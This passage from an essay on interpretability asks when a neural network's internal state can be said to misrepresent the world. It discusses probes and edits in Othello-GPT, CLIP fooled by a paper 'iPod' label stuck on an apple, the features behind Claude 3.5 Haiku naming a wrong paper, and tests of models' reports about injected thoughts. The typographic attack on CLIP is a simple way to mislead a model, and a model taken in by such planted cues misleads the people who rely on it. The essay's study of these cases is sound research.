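The output has to change in the expected way, not just get worse. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

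Harding illustrates the last test with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose a model wrongly judges it ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the relevant activity until probes classify the word as a noun, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activity misrepresented "waltzes". The test looks for an actual error, although the criterion requires only that such an error be possible.

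It is hard to change one represented property and leave everything else as it was, because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to change whether a noun is represented as singular or plural might also scramble information about the sentence's structure. Harding recommends using further probes to check that other properties have stayed roughly the same, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Researchers sometimes copy in the activity that another input produced, such as a photograph of a real cow. But this assumes that the network represented that photograph correctly, which is the sort of thing they are trying to test.

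If the activity carries no information about horses, it doesn't misrepresent them, because it doesn't represent them at all.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and judges outputs by their success at a task. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets similar conditions but doesn't require success. In his example, a person lines up an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round and keeps getting lost, but she is still using the map. A network could misuse an accurate state in the same way, and there would then be no error in the state to correct. Two errors could also cancel out. Correcting one would then make the output worse, so a failed correction test doesn't prove that a state was right.

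### Is the state wrong, or the probe?

If the probe reads "horse" when the photograph shows a cow, the mistake may be the probe's rather than the network's, so researchers have to look at what the rest of the network does. Baker and colleagues describe a hand that grasps where there is no object. A natural explanation is that some internal state had the effects it would have had if an object were there. Similarly, if the captioning network goes on to mention a mane and a saddle, its later processing is proceeding as it would if the photograph showed a horse.

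| Probe reads | Later processing suits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | A horse | The state is a candidate for error |
| "Horse" | A cow | The probe is wrong, or the network isn't using this state |
| "Cow" | A horse | The probe has missed something, or later processing has misused an accurate state |

Baker and colleagues illustrate misuse with someone who has just put on glasses that shift or flip what she sees. She reaches to the left of a cup that is on her right. Her visual system's activity still carries nearly all the information about where the cup is, but the rest of her brain uses that activity in a way that no longer suits it. We can say either that her visual system misrepresents the cup or that her motor system misuses a good signal. Measuring the amount of information can't settle which description is right, because the glasses barely change it.

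Even when the probe and the later processing both suggest a horse, some other state might be producing the caption. To test this, researchers need to shift the probed state towards "cow" and see whether the mane and saddle disappear from the caption.

The disjunction problem remains, since the state might mean "horse or cow at dusk". A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests looking at what the state leads a system to predict. If somebody shone a torch on the animal, would the system expect a horse, or would it be prepared for either brown fur or black and white patches? If the animal were a cow, a confident prediction of a horse would be wrong in an ordinary, checkable way.

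This is a good test, but frequencies can make its result ambiguous. In the earlier example of the thousand animals, a system whose state meant "horse or cow at dusk" should still expect a horse with a probability of about 96%, so a fairly confident expectation of a horse would fit either content. The test distinguishes the two contents better if the state has fired equally often for both animals, because the disjunction then supports only a 50% expectation of a horse. The prediction also needs its own correctness condition. Training may supply one for a network that has learned to predict the next frame of a video, but the test doesn't.

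### An edited board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. So a single move can alter many squares, and which moves are legal depends on the whole position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the board or the rules.

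The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained version. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. In games that included the fourth, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. For the intervention, they stopped the model partway through its calculation and changed its activity until the probe classified one square as a different colour. If the model used this internal board, its predictions should fit the edited position.

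To score the predictions, they counted the legal moves in the edited position and took that many of the model's most probable moves. Each illegal move among these counted as an error, as did each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 tests, the edited positions could never arise in a real game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is hard to explain by the model having learned which moves usually follow which, since no game had ever led to such a position.

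Nanda and colleagues later showed that a probe can easily give a misleading picture of the same network. Linear probes used to classify discs as black or white were wrong about roughly a quarter of squares. Linear probes used to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were right about up to 99.6%. Anybody who trusted the earlier linear probe would have concluded that the network kept a very inaccurate board, when the probe was testing for the wrong property. Adding the new probe's direction to the network's activity also changed its predictions, and average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

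The edited board is a clear case of a network acting on a state that doesn't match its world, but the experimenters wrote that error into the network. Li and colleagues found that when they edited only one layer, later layers drew on unedited information about the game and began to restore the original square, so they had to repeat the edit in several layers.

Here too, the state could have a disjunctive content, "this disc is mine, or somebody has tampered with this state", which would make the edited state true. But nobody tampered with the network during training, so its training doesn't support that content. This disjunction is much less tempting than "horse or cow at dusk". The state could also mean "the moves so far leave this disc mine", which is about the list of moves and not about a board. No experiment could distinguish this from "this disc is mine", because the moves determine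 the position, but the edited state is false on both readings.

Even without any intervention, Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of a game, but the model often found the legal moves anyway, sometimes in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. If a probe's reading is wrong but the model behaves correctly, we have no reason to say that the model misrepresented the board. Perhaps it had a simpler way of finding legal moves when few empty squares were left. But it still used the board to some extent, since edits in the second half of the game still reduced the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

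A better place to look for spontaneous errors would be the version of the model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Researchers could check whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board that the probe decodes, and whether correcting that board also corrects the move. But the best probe of this network misclassified 9.4% of squares, so many apparent errors in the network's state would be measurement errors.

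*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board. This strengthens the case that such models carry information about the board, but interventions are still needed to show that a model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the original findings as evidence that a language model can keep track of a changing state.

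### A paper label on an apple

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI fooled a network called CLIP by changing only its input. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. When it receives a picture and a list of descriptions, it gives each description a probability. Shown a Granny Smith apple, it gave "Granny Smith" a probability of about 86%. When the researchers stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" about 0.1%.

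The unlabelled apple was the control, and it shows that the label made the difference. The researchers also found units inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of something and to its written name. One, for example, responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". This suggests how the label could have worked, since the word can produce much of the activity that the object would.

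The researchers staged the scene, but the network's response came from its ordinary processing. In that respect, the apple case is more like the cow at dusk than like the edited Othello board.

A disjunctive content fits this case at least as well as the simple one. The state was wrong if it means "iPod", but right if it means "an iPod, or the word 'iPod'". CLIP's training gives some support to the second content, because people who post a picture with "iPod" written on it are quite likely to use the word in the caption. For a network whose task is to match pictures with captions, treating the written word as a sign of "iPod" may be a success. The list of descriptions also had no entry for an apple with a note on it, so CLIP could not have given the answer a person would give.

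CLIP does nothing with the picture after scoring the descriptions, so there is little later processing to examine. One could connect it to a network that describes pictures in detail. If the description mentioned a screen and a headphone socket, the combined system would be acting as if there were an iPod. If it mentioned a note stuck to an apple instead, CLIP's activity had carried the right information, and the mistake arose when CLIP had to choose from the list.

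### A name that the model recognised

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more natural error in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku whose active parts, called features, were easier to interpret. They could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

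Some of the features they found are active by default when a user asks a question, and lead the model to say that it can't answer. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and things, suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "known answer" features came on and the model said basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the "can't answer" features stayed on and the model declined. The researchers then induced an error, as with the edited board, by turning up the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model said that he played chess.

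The researchers also found that when the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that other people had written. The "known answer" features had come on and suppressed the features that would have made it decline to answer. Presumably they came on because Karpathy's name was common in the training data. When the researchers weakened a few of the "known answer" features, the output changed to an apology and a statement that the model couldn't name a specific paper with confidence.

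This comes close to passing Harding's correction test. The model made a mistake, the researchers changed a state that seemed responsible, and the output improved as one would expect if that state had wrongly indicated that the model knew the answer. They made the change in the original model, so the result doesn't rest only on the approximate copy.

But it isn't clear that the state was wrong. If the features mean "I know the answer", they were wrong. If they mean "this name is familiar", they were correct, because Karpathy's name was familiar, and the mistake was to treat familiarity as a reason to answer. The second meaning also fits Jordan and Batkin. On that reading, the model misused an accurate state, as in the last row of the table about horses.

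To help choose between these contents, researchers could ask the model many questions about the same familiar person, some of which it can answer and some of which it can't. If the features were just as active for both kinds of question, they would be tracking the name. If they were usually more active for questions the model gets right, "I know the answer" would become more plausible, and the occasional strong response to a question it gets wrong would look like misrepresentation.

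### Checking a model's reports about itself

Researchers can sometimes create the fact that a model's state is supposed to be about. In another 2025 study, Lindsey added activity associated with a concept to language models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. Their answers could then be right or wrong about their own activity, and Lindsey knew exactly what had been added. The models sometimes said they noticed something and named the concept.

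According to Williams and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald showed in 2026 that a model may detect that someone has interfered with its activity without having direct access to which concept was added. They concluded that Lindsey's results establish the ability to detect interference but not direct access to the concept.

So a false report might not show that an internal state misidentified the concept. Suppose the researchers add activity for "ocean" and the model reports noticing a thought about bread. If the model can detect only that something is unusual, it may represent that correctly and guess the rest.

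A false alarm would be a better test case, since it would let researchers compare an internal state with both the facts and the model's behaviour. Suppose the model reports an injected thought when nobody has injected one, the state that normally detects interference is active, and suppressing that state removes the report. The researchers would still have to ask whether the state represents interference or only unusual activity, which an odd prompt might cause without any interference.

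### Who decides what counts as a match?

A successful experiment of this kind shows that a network acts on a state that doesn't match the world in a respect the experimenters chose. They decided to train a probe for "horse" rather than "horse, or cow at dusk", and they decided what would count as a better output.

Baker and colleagues discuss a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responded in the same way to an electric socket that looks like a face. The information alone would allow the content "a face or something face-like", but the response to the socket becomes an error if the researcher assumes that the task is to identify other people. That assumption is sensible for human beings, but it doesn't come from the brain recording. Harding also stipulates the task, and she describes her notion of representation as relative to it. She accepts that if no edit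 can change one of two correlated properties without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activity represents.

The choice matters a great deal for the mislabelled raccoons in the previous section. Suppose researchers edit the network's "cat" state for one of the 30, and the network outputs "raccoon" instead.

| How they score the answer | Effect of the edit | What the correction test implies |
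|---|---|---|
| By the animal in the photograph | The answer improves | The original state was wrong |
| By the label that the staff gave it | The answer gets worse | The edit introduced an error |

The network, the photograph and the edit are the same in both rows, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either way of scoring. Either way, the edit shows that the network's answer depended on the state.
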